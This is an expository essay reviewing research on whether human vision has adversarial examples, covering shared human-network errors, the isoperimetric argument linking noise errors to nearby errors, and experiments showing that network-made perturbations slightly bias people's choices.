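Two people can misidentify the same picture but give different wrong answers. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on wrong answers separately, counting only the pictures that both observers got wrong. Under mild distortion, people often chose the same wrong category, as if the picture contained misleading evidence for it. They did so less often as the distortion grew. At low contrast, people failed on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer, as one would expect if they were guessing.

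Confusion between two categories can also be mostly in one direction. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, looked for this in the 2018 distortion data. If people call 7% of cats dogs but only 3% of dogs cats, for example, the difference for that pair is 0.04. The sixteen categories make 120 pairs.

| | People | Networks |
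|---|---|---|
| Pairs with any difference between the two directions | 71% | 54% |
| Average difference in those pairs | 0.042 | 0.141 |

People therefore have many weak biases, while networks have fewer but stronger ones. The first row is less reliable than the second because it counts any difference at all, and small samples produce some differences by chance. In the second row, each participant averaged between 0.024 and 0.043, while the standard networks and most of those trained on distortions averaged at least 0.121. Training on a mixture of noises weakened the biases to the human level or below, but did not spread them over as many pairs as in people.

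The category that attracted the most wrong answers changed less from one distortion to the next for people than for the networks. On Caglar and colleagues' measure of this stability, people scored 0.73 and the networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46. People's wrong answers therefore favor fairly predictable categories, even though no single confusion dominates.

### Pictures that divide people, and pictures on the edge

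People disagree about some pictures even when nobody has degraded them. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10 and released them as CIFAR-10H. Nearly everyone agreed on most of the pictures, but the votes split on a minority, often between similar categories such as cat and dog, where a picture 32 pixels wide leaves out the detail needed to tell them apart. The splits are useful because they show which pictures are near a boundary between categories for people, without anyone having to decide on the right answer.

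People and networks have trouble with partly different pictures. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that people were less accurate than networks overall on its task, but more accurate on pictures where the networks had low confidence or gave different answers.

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the point at which people stop recognising an image. They started with a recognisable photograph and made slightly reduced versions by cropping it or lowering the resolution. They showed each version to different people, since anyone who had seen the larger picture would recognise the smaller one. If most people could still name the object, the researchers reduced that version again. They stopped at a "minimal recognisable image", which most people can name although most fail on every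 slightly reduced version of it. At that last step, the share of people who recognised the picture often fell from most to hardly any.

In one sense, this is a natural case of high sensitivity to a small change. The procedure guarantees that recognition crosses the halfway mark, but not that it drops steeply. Recognition could have slipped from 55% to 45%, but instead it collapsed. This means that recognition of these fragments depends on particular details, such as a short piece of contour, and that people share this dependence.

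This experiment is still very different from the example of the banana that turns into a crocodile. It starts with a fragment that people can only just recognise, and removing part of it takes away evidence. People then fail to recognise the object, but they don't confidently see a different one. Even a crop that looks slight is also a large change by the norms usually used to measure adversarial changes. The experiment does resemble an adversarial attack in how it searched, because the researchers used people's answers to decide which change to try next. The search was very coarse, with only a handful of options at each step, but it still found steep drops in recognition.

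### From visible errors to hidden ones

Because people share so many errors, a picture that misleads one person will probably mislead others. An experimenter who found an adversarial example with one group of people could reasonably expect it to work on another. The mistakes people ordinarily make also suggest where to start looking. For example, it should be easier to alter a picture of a helmet so that people see a bowl than so that they see a crocodile.

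None of this shows how many hidden errors there are, because a deliberate search can find failures that random changes miss, as it did with Szegedy and colleagues' handwritten digits. Suppose someone saw 82,880 random perturbations of one photograph, as many as there were trials in the 2018 experiments, and never made a mistake. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as one perturbation in 28,000 could still fool that person. Even if only tiny changes are allowed, there are so many possible perturbations that one in 28,000 would be far more than anyone could ever show.

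People's ability to cope with unfamiliar distortions is some evidence against widespread hidden failures, because it suggests that they don't rely on one fragile cue. It is weak evidence, though, because a vision system's worst failures can stay hidden until someone searches for them, as happened with Reznik and colleagues' networks. Each of their four main networks matched people's choices 65% to 72% of the time on pictures built from disagreements between other networks, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pictures built to make that network disagree with another. Agreement was that low even where all ten participants had given the same answer. Apart from the cropping experiment, nobody in the studies above chose pictures by searching for a person's mistakes.

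## The argument that human vision has hidden failures

Nobody has shown that a tiny perturbation can make a person see a crocodile in a clear photograph of bananas. Some researchers think this tells us little, because nobody has been able to look properly. Their argument has four premises:

1. People sometimes misidentify pictures.
2. Pictures have so many pixel values that errors can be too rare to meet by chance and still lie very close to most pictures.
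3. Finding errors of that kind takes a directed search, such as following a gradient.
4. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain.

If these premises are all true, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that people have such failures. If the searches so far had only a 5% chance of finding an existing failure, finding none should lower that estimate to 49%. If they had a 90% chance, the estimate should fall to 9%. The argument therefore gives no positive reason to believe in hidden failures unless the second premise is true of people, which is the hardest part to establish.

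### Where the argument came from

Kriegeskorte (2015) gives an early version of this argument in *Deep Neural Networks*, a review of neural networks as models of the brain. The review points out that the usual attack requires full knowledge of a network's connections, and that no method of studying the brain comes close to providing this. Human vision might therefore have adversarial examples that nobody can construct. They might even differ from person to person, so that an image made to fool one person would not fool another.

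Kriegeskorte also gives a reason to expect hidden failures. Anyone who learns to recognise objects has to generalise from a limited number of examples to a vast number of possible images, using an inductive bias, meaning assumptions about which images belong together. If these assumptions are imperfect, some images will get the wrong label, and Kriegeskorte thinks it "appears inevitable" that someone with enough knowledge could construct such images. Evolution would have had little reason to remove these failures, because vision has to work under natural conditions, where no predator or rival could read an animal's neural connections and hold a tailored image steady on its retina.

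This makes it plausible that some images cause errors, but not that those images are close to ordinary pictures. An imperfect learner could make all its mistakes on strange images that look like nothing in particular.

If failures are peculiar to individuals, experiments may miss them. A perturbation that fools one participant in a hundred raises the group's error rate by one percentage point, which an experimenter would probably put down to chance. A commenter on the forum post *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* expects most human cases to be specific to individuals, like the single-pixel changes that fool one network and no others.

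Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others, and Kriegeskorte notes that this happens more often when the networks learned from the same pictures. People have similar eyes, grow up among similar objects and make many of the same ordinary mistakes, so one would expect them to share at least some hidden failures too.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that their perturbations influenced people who saw a picture briefly but generally not people who had unlimited time. They suggest that feedback within the visual system may make unhurried people robust, or that unhurried people may still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that nobody can find using networks without such feedback. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because under either explanation, perturbations made with those networks would fail when people have time to look.

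The 2024 forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that people find it hard to believe a small change could transform what they see perhaps because they have not imagined the right change. Others in forum discussions disagree, and expect that even someone with full access to a brain would not find a small change that makes a picture of a cat look like a rocket.

### How errors can be both rare and close

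*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a simple experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that illustrates the second premise. A network learned to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 10 million random ones. Its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The boundary needed to lie between the two spheres everywhere to classify every point correctly, but along most of its axes it lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network got some points on the spheres wrong.

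Random points didn't reveal this because each one is spread over all the axes, and the network's errors along different axes cancel out. The network makes a mistake only when a point lies mostly along a few badly placed axes. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, but someone who knows where the axes are can pick one immediately.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) connect rare errors to nearby ones more generally. They consider copies of a picture with Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical shift is about 25 steps out of 255. The L2 norm of the noise is close to σ√n for a picture with n values, which is about 39 for 150,528 values at this σ.

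Take a classifier that simply adds up weighted pixel values, like the four-pixel example earlier. Its boundary is flat, and only movement straight towards the boundary can change its answer. In that one direction the noise still has a standard deviation of just 0.1, however many pixels there are. The rest of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary and has no effect. If the picture is a distance d from the boundary, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is

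μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and d is 0.23. Random noise with an L2 norm of 39 causes an error only once in a hundred tries, but a perturbation about 170 times smaller, in the right direction, is enough to reach one. For example, it could change about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by a single step out of 255.

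Real classifiers don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to a set of errors of any shape. It implies that if a fixed classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, where μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

To see why, start with the set of errors and expand it to include every image within a distance ε. Of all sets that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary gains copies most slowly as it expands. After the expansion, it contains a share

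Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ)

which reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A set of any other shape gets there at least as soon. By the same formula, doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 covers at least 99% of the copies when μ is 1%.

This distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer. For a picture with 150,528 values and σ = 0.1:

| Share of noisy copies that are errors | At least half the copies lie this close to an error (L2) | Noise norm divided by this distance |
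|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 | about 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | about 170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | about 130 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | about 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | about 65 |

If one noisy copy in a billion caused an error, someone who looked at a new copy every second would take about 32 years, on average, to make their first error. Yet at least half of the copies they saw would be within 0.60 of an error. The second premise is therefore mathematically sound, and it requires only a very small error rate.

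### Whether the theorem applies to people

People do misidentify pictures with heavy noise, but there are two problems with putting their error rate into the formula.

The theorem is about the noisy copies, but the question about human vision is about the clean picture. A hypothetical observer might recognise a panda whenever the noise has an L2 norm below 38.96 and fail whenever it is larger. At σ = 0.1, the norms cluster so closely around 38.80 that only 1% of copies exceed this limit. The theorem holds for this observer, because half of the copies are within about 0.16 of a picture the observer gets wrong. But the clean picture is 38.96 away from the nearest such picture, so no small perturbation of it could fool the observer. People could be somewhat like this, if they fail on noisy pictures mainly because the noise hides the object.

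For networks, the clean picture usually has errors nearby, but Ford and colleagues showed this by experiment, not from the theorem. They found the noise level at which each network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to search for the error nearest to the clean picture. Most distances were close to those predicted by the flat-boundary formula. In one case, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label 0.1% of the copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 away, and they found one at 0.189. When they accepted any wrong label, they found an error at 0.024.

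Adversarial training moved networks' errors further from the clean picture than the formula predicts. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small perturbations without getting better at classifying noisy digits. Errors under noise therefore suggest that a classifier also makes errors near clean pictures, but they don't guarantee it, and nobody has measured how the two are related in people.

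The theorem also assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, which people don't always do. Suppose someone answers wrongly on 1% of trials with noisy copies of a panda. At one extreme, they misclassify 1% of the copies every time and never misclassify the rest, so there is a fixed set of errors and the theorem applies to it. At the other extreme, they have a 1% chance of misclassifying each copy every time they see it, as happens with lapses of attention. Then there may be no image that they usually get wrong, and so no set of errors to which the theorem could measure distance.

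Different people's errors on distorted pictures overlap more than chance predicts, so at least some errors depend on the picture, though others are probably random. Showing one person the same noisy copies many times would reveal how many depend on the picture.

The theorem would apply to the errors a brain would make at a given instant if its state at that instant fixed its answer to every image. But by the next glance the state has changed, and the nearest error may be somewhere else. An attacker needs a perturbation that works most of the time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

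A more basic objection to arguing from people's ordinary mistakes is that ordinary and adversarial errors can differ. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained networks on a controlled visual task with effectively unlimited training data. The networks' ordinary errors occurred near the true boundary between categories, on images that people also find harder, while their adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbations that produced images the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Most of the remaining errors were near the true boundary and looked like ordinary mistakes on difficult images.

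A classifier can therefore make ordinary mistakes but few inexcusable ones. Confusing a helmet with a bowl at a glance shows that people have trouble near the boundary between two similar shapes. It is weak evidence about whether a slight change to a clear photograph of bananas could make them see a crocodile.

### Searching without a gradient

The fourth premise is true, and the gradient is far out of reach. An experimenter could try to estimate it by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how a person's answers shift. When the person is close to evenly split between two labels, detecting a shift of one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 answers. Doing this for all 150,528 values would take 1.5 billion answers, or 48 years at one per second without sleep. Changing a single value would also shift the answers by far less than one percentage point, and on a clear picture nearly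 every answer would be correct, which leaves even less to measure.

But a directed search can work without a gradient. Reznik and colleagues, for example, built their images with an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts 130 numbers fed into an image generator. In each round, the program scored 22 candidate images by the networks' answers and used the scores to choose the next candidates. Each run lasted at most 500 rounds, or about 11,000 images. A person could look at that many in just over six hours, at two seconds each.

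Running this search on a person would still be much harder. The networks returned exact probabilities, so the program could tell when a candidate was slightly better than the last. A person gives one answer, which may differ next time, so they would have to see each candidate repeatedly. Using a generator also makes the search manageable only because the program looks for any suitable image, whereas the original problem was to find a small change to a given photograph.

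The third and fourth premises support a weaker conclusion than "nobody can search". Researchers can let people's answers guide a search, as in the cropping experiment described earlier, or search with networks that stand in for the brain. These methods could find failures that are fairly large or that people share with networks. They would probably miss the kind Kriegeskorte suggested, which occurs only with tiny changes to an image and in one person's brain.

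### Biological reasons for robustness

Several features of human vision could make hidden failures less likely, although each leaves gaps.

Fine detail that fools a network may never reach a person's brain, because the eye has low acuity outside the fovea and is more sensitive to some colours than others. Very faint patterns are also invisible, and changing pixel values by one or two steps out of 255 is near the limit of what people can see.

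These limits rule out many perturbations, but the remaining ones can still fool a network. Elsayed and colleagues put a layer in front of some of their networks that blurred the picture more towards its edges, roughly as the eye does. One of these networks, Inception V4, labelled 75% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. It labelled none correctly when the pictures were perturbed to fool it and nine other networks, with no pixel value changed by more than 32 out of 255. Blurring forces an attacker to use coarser patterns, but with changes of that size, coarser patterns were still enough to fool the network.

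**Neural noise**, the random variation in the brain's signals, makes it harder to design a perturbation that causes an error. Noise can even guarantee that small perturbations won't change the most common answer. Salvatore and colleagues mention a defence that uses this by averaging a network's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Suppose the only randomness in a person's answers were equivalent to noise with σ = 0.1 on each pixel value, and the person got a certain picture right 99% of the time. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.23 could make them wrong more often than right.

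This is the earlier formula in reverse, and the protection it provides is small. The L∞ budget of 0.01 in the crocodile conjecture allows an L2 norm of up to 3.9, about 17 times as much. Noise in the brain also enters at many stages and has no simple equivalent in pixel values.

Each eye movement places the picture on a different part of the retina, so a perturbation has to work from several positions. This is why Kriegeskorte mentions holding the image steady. Attackers have the same difficulty with networks when an image is rotated or resized. Elsayed and colleagues cite a picture of a cat that a network labels as a computer even after both changes. The perturbation has features that look computer-like to people. A perturbation that still works when the eyes move may therefore have to be one that people can see and make sense of.

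Extra glances at an image help only if most of them are correct. If a person has a 20% chance of misreading the image on each of five independent glances and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong final answer falls to about 6%. If a perturbation causes a misreading on 80% of glances, that chance rises to about 94%.

**Feedback.** The networks in the 2018 experiment passed signals only forward, while the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to reach the inferior temporal cortex. According to Kriegeskorte, strong distinctions between object categories appear in recordings of human brain activity only after 200 milliseconds, which suggests that later processing contributes a good deal.

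One proposal is that the brain makes a quick guess and then checks whether the guessed object would have produced the image on the retina. If a perturbed picture of bananas prompted the guess "crocodile", the check would reject it, because a crocodile doesn't look like a bunch of bananas. Kriegeskorte regards how the brain combines these two processes as an unsolved problem. If the brain does work this way, an attacker would have to fool both the guess and the check. That is harder but not obviously impossible, since the brain also has to learn what crocodiles look like from a limited number of examples.

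People's reliance on shape is the main reason Wichmann and Geirhos give for the crocodile conjecture. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that when shape and texture conflict in a picture, people follow shape 96% of the time and a very large network does so 87% of the time, which was a record for networks. Another commenter replies that networks of this kind still have adversarial examples, though these examples look less strange to people. If so, preferring shape changes which perturbations work without removing them all. The comparison isn't decisive, because the gap between 87% and 96% could matter, and because people and networks may detect shape in quite different ways.

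These features give more reason to doubt that tiny, invisible perturbations can fool people than to doubt that moderate ones can. To fool a person, a perturbation would probably have to be coarse enough to pass through the eye, strong enough to stand out from neural noise, and stable across glances.

### The dimensional argument

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on how much of the space of possible images it assigns to each category, rather than on the number of pixels. These amounts can differ greatly between two classifiers. If the number of pixels alone caused adversarial examples, people and networks looking at the same picture should be equally vulnerable.

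As in the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, they estimate the number of independent directions in which a category's images vary. To get a network's images, they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network confidently labels the image as, say, a cat. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions, their main measure is

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

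The ratio is k if the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. It was over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for a standard network trained on ImageNet, and about 20 for photographs of a single ImageNet category.

CLIP, a network that matches pictures to descriptions, gave a similar result. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 directions, as did the images it matched to a meaningless string of letters. All of these images look like noise to people.

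The link to adversarial examples is geometric. Two random images with D pixel values between 0 and 1 differ by D/6, on average, in squared L2 distance. Suppose a category varies widely in d directions. An image outside it can reach it by closing the gap in the other D − d directions, so the squared distance is about

(D − d)/6

plus a correction if the category is not wide enough in its own directions. The more directions a category fills, the closer every other image is to it. In Salvatore and colleagues' simplified model of pictures with 3,072 values, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a category with few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills the space.

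The model explains the trend better than the size of the effect. A squared distance of 50 means an L2 distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 allows at most 1.7 for pictures of this size. Measurements on real networks fit the argument better, since the distance from random noise to a category fell towards zero as the category's dimension rose. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise.

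If the images that people accept as crocodiles varied in only about 20 directions, nearly every other picture would be far from all of them. The second premise would then be false for people, and the crocodile conjecture would probably be true. Salvatore and colleagues treat the figure of 20 as describing human perception, but they measured it on photographs that people had put in a category, not on every image that a person would accept.

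The comparison is uneven because the network's images came from a deliberate search that started from noise, while those for human vision came from an existing collection. If the network had been measured the same way, using only the photographs it correctly labels as crocodiles, the result would also have been about 20, because these are mostly the same photographs used for human vision.

People recognise a cat in line drawings, silhouettes and noisy pictures, not just photographs. They also still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel value, so in a strict sense the images they accept vary in all 150,528 directions. This barely raises the participation ratio, because the ratio depends mostly on the largest variances. If pixel values vary across a category's photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, adding noise with σ = 0.1 would raise the ratio only from 20 to about 27. The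 ratio can therefore be low even when people tolerate a good deal of change in every direction.

There is still some evidence that people's categories are narrower than those of standard networks. People see only noise in images that these networks confidently label as cats, so human categories exclude at least those images. When Salvatore and colleagues searched the narrowest categories of the most robust networks, which had ratios of around 100, they sometimes found a recognisable horse, dog or deer. This fits the idea that human categories are narrow too, but doesn't show how narrow. Measuring that would mean adjusting noise until a person confidently saw a cat, and repeating this thousands of times. Nobody can do this for a person either without a gradient.

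## Experiments with perturbations made by standard networks

Perturbations made with standard networks shift people's answers by a few percentage points in the direction the networks predict, but people usually still recognise the original object.

### Errors at a glance

In the 2018 experiment, Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people on three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They perturbed each photograph until all ten of their networks labelled it as the other category in its pair. The perturbations had an L∞ norm of 32 out of 255, large enough for people to notice. Participants looked at a mark in the centre of the screen and saw a photograph there for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten masks of 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

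A perturbation this strong might cause errors just by making the picture worse. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same norm because it contains the same pixel changes, but they no longer line up with the object. The researchers tested both versions on two networks that had not been used to make the perturbations. The original perturbations fooled these networks on 57% to 89% of pictures, depending on the network and the categories, while the flipped ones fooled them on at most 1.5%.

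People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues later analyzed the same data and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Most participants worked on more than one pair of categories, which gives 91 results in all. Accuracy was lower with the original perturbation in 61 of them, compared with the roughly 45 expected if flipping made no difference. The effect was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

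The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that the perturbations simply hid parts of the object. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often broke up the edges of objects. A perturbation that lines up with a cat's ears can hide them, but an upside-down copy will probably miss them. Participants might then make more errors with the original perturbation without seeing anything doglike.

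Another part of the experiment tested whether the perturbations do more than hide the original object. Participants saw a picture from neither category, such as an aeroplane, with a slightly stronger perturbation towards "cat" or "dog", and still had to choose between those two answers. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer either one, yet participants chose the target category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories. The perturbations therefore gave people some information about the target category, though they may also have hidden the original object. The bias towards the target category appeared in quick answers but was not significant in slow ones.

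### Why errors are easy to cause at a glance

One reviewer of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues objected that cats and dogs look alike to anyone who sees them so briefly, and that people normally look for as long as they like. If participants are already close to making a mistake, a very small change to the image is enough to cause one.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer's evidence for "cat" over "dog" varies from one look at a cat to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "dog" whenever the evidence is below zero. If the average evidence is m, the error rate is Φ(−m), where Φ(t) is again the share of a standard bell curve below t.

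A perturbation that lowers the evidence by 0.2 raises the error rate from 15.9% to 21.2% if m is 1, as it might be after a glance. If m is 3, as it might be after a long look, the error rate rises from 0.13% to 0.26%, or about one extra error in 800 pictures. The perturbation changes the evidence by the same amount in both cases, but an experimenter could hardly measure the extra errors in the second.

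Participants saw the images briefly and chose between similar categories, which is a good reason not to expect errors at this rate in everyday life, or between categories as different as bananas and crocodiles. But these conditions don't explain the effect, because they were the same when the perturbation was upside down.

The effect of perturbations on people who take their time is less clear than Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018. They based their claim about unhurried viewers mainly on how the pictures looked to them, though they also emailed 13 participants after the experiment about the spider that many people had taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people the cat-and-dog task without a time limit and found the error rates mentioned earlier, 13.5% with the original perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

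That gap is about as large as the effect when people see the image only briefly, whereas in the simple model it should almost vanish. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have covered parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which looking longer can't restore.

### Choosing between two versions of one picture

Experiment 1 in Veerabadran and colleagues' paper is the 2018 experiment reported again, so it isn't an independent replication. In Experiments 2 to 4, they tested smaller perturbations and longer viewing, which required a task that participants couldn't answer just by recognizing the object. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named category (for example, "Which image looks more cat-like?"). Both versions show the same object, so if the perturbations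 had no effect, people should choose each one half the time.

The researchers made the perturbations with six networks and limited the change to any pixel value to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255 (the L∞ limit). People took part online, on different screens and at different distances, so the perturbations had to work even after the picture was rotated, resized or shifted.

| Experiment | People | Original picture | The two versions | Choices above 50% (95% interval) |
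|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | The named category, such as a cat | One perturbed to be more catlike, one to be less catlike | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Something else | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards a third category, such as "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

These figures are averages over the four budgets. The bias grew with the budget but was statistically reliable in all three experiments even at a budget of 2.

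Each experiment rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In Experiment 2, the more catlike version might just be sharper, since a sharp picture of a cat looks more like a cat than a blurred one. Sharpness is a less likely explanation in Experiment 3, because both versions contain the same pixel changes. But a perturbation can be easier to see in one position than in its mirror image, so participants might have picked the version that looked more distorted. A separate test showed that the version perturbed towards the named category did look more distorted, but that people weren't choosing it for that reason.

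Experiment 4 has the best control. Participants saw the same kinds of pairs in separate blocks of trials, and the question changed between blocks from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like". Suppose 70% of people preferred one version for an unrelated reason, such as sharpness. Participants would agree with the networks 70% of the time on one question and 30% on the other, which averages to no bias. Any bias that remains must depend on the category in the question. However, the question is strange, and people asked which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat may interpret it in different ways.

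Further checks found no sign that the effect came from a few unusual pictures or the most conspicuous perturbations. Some pictures influenced separate groups of participants, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on individual peculiarities. However, the networks were poor at predicting which pictures would have the largest effect. The rank correlations between people's bias on a picture and that of a network not used to make the perturbations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. Squared, these correlations mean that the network accounted for only about 2% to 8% of the variation in how the pictures ranked.

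At the smallest budget, the effect on any one person is tiny. In Experiment 4, people's choices matched the networks' prediction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that hadn't helped make the perturbations. Each participant made 96 choices, not counting attention checks, so about 24 at each budget. At that rate, the effect is about one extra choice above chance for every two people, which is why the researchers needed hundreds of participants. Inattention explains little of the gap between people and the network. If 10% of choices were random clicks, the rest would still have matched the prediction only 52.2% of the time.

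Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two network designs. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the picture, an approach loosely modeled on the visual cortex. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other. In a version of Experiment 4, perturbations from the convolutional networks produced a bias of 1.5 points and those from the self-attention networks produced one of 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

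Another 396 people compared two versions of each picture, both perturbed towards the same category with a budget of 16, one by each network design. They chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 points more often than chance. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges in the picture, and people leaned slightly towards versions with stronger edges. The two designs may differ in how well they match human vision, or people may have preferred more visible structure of any kind. This test can't use the control from Experiment 4 to rule out the second explanation, since there is no second category to ask about.

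Elsayed and colleagues had suspected that blurring the networks' input as the eye does was important, but in the later experiments it did not reliably increase bias. This suggests that the shared sensitivity doesn't depend on copying either the eye or the wiring of the visual cortex. Veerabadran and colleagues think it comes from statistical regularities in photographs, which people and networks both learn.

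### Why a bias is not a misperception

Write cat(x) for how catlike a picture x looks to someone and omelette(x) for how much it looks like an omelette. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two perturbations, a person prefers the first version as more catlike when

cat(x + δ₁) > cat(x + δ₂)

but mistakes it for a cat only when

cat(x + δ₁) > omelette(x + δ₁)

Suppose the picture scores 90 out of 100 for "omelette" and 1 for "cat". A perturbation that raises the cat score from 1 to 1.1 may be enough for people to pick that picture in the comparison, but it is far too small to make anyone see a cat. The comparison can detect such small changes because it leaves out the omelette score, which would normally determine the answer.

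In the bell-curve model, choosing one version 52% of the time corresponds to a difference in evidence of about 0.05. On a clear picture with m at 3, a shift of that size would cause about one extra error in 4,000 looks. This is only a rough illustration, because the variation from look to look could be quite different in the two tasks, but it shows how a reliable bias can coexist with almost perfect recognition.

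Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, and participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. Two of the researchers write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) that participants in the comparison tasks still saw the original object clearly and typically felt that their choice between the versions was arbitrary. They may have been using a signal too weak to notice.

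A budget of 2 is within the limit in the crocodile conjecture, and viewing time was unlimited. The result doesn't refute the conjecture, since a preference isn't a wrong answer, but it counts against the stronger view that perturbations this small have no effect on human vision.

The conditions that reveal the bias also limit the practical risk. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could use perturbations on a large scale to influence people, for example by making a politician's photograph look more trustworthy. They tested only categories of objects and animals, so we can't tell from these experiments whether that would work. In ordinary life, people also have other reasons for choosing, which could easily outweigh a bias of a few points.

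Other perturbations might affect people more. Adversarially trained networks have since produced perturbations with much larger effects, although at larger budgets.

### Brain activity without a change in judgement

If perturbations influence people without their noticing, they should leave some trace in the brain. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) looked for this trace using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. Fourteen people saw 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures appeared in four forms: unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from two attacks that made a standard network label every picture "gibbon".

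For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how much the patterns of activity in an area of visual cortex differed. They compared these 1,128 differences with the corresponding differences inside the network. If pairs that produce very different activity in the network also do so in the brain, the two systems organise the pictures in similar ways.

In several brain areas, the organisation of the adversarial pictures had a small but significant resemblance to the network's organisation of the unaltered ones. The researchers found no such resemblance when people saw the unaltered pictures or the ones with random noise. This is strange, because one would expect the closest match when people and the network had both seen the unaltered pictures. The correlations were small and the brain signals noisy, so the pattern may not hold up in a larger study.

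The perturbations didn't affect participants' judgements. Participants pressed a button whenever a picture belonged to the same group, animate or inanimate, as the previous one. They were right 97.5% of the time with unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% with the two attacks, and 99.2% with random noise. Their response times didn't differ significantly either. Han and colleagues suggest that a later stage of the visual pathway corrects the effect of the perturbation.

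That is possible, but the results can be explained without a correction. Two kinds of visible noise look different, so they should produce different activity in visual cortex even if neither makes a picture look like a gibbon. The task was also too easy to reveal a small effect, for the same reason that long viewing times hide one. Half the pictures were faces of people or animals, so a participant who saw a gibbon in one would still have correctly judged it animate.

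### Guessing what a machine would say

Other experiments test whether people can tell why a network gave a strange answer. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that identifies pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They then asked participants to guess its answer for each of a series of odd images.

Many of these were fooling images, which are patterns generated from scratch so that a network confidently labels them as a familiar object. One is a round golden blob that a network labels "bagel". Fooling images aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they aren't made by perturbing a correctly recognised image. Other experiments used perturbed digits, photographs with a perturbed patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with perturbed surfaces.

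Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. These percentages can be high even when agreement is weak, because a person who matches the network on slightly more pictures than chance counts as much as one who matches it on all of them. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data the average share of pictures on which people gave the network's answer.

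| Task | People who agreed more than chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
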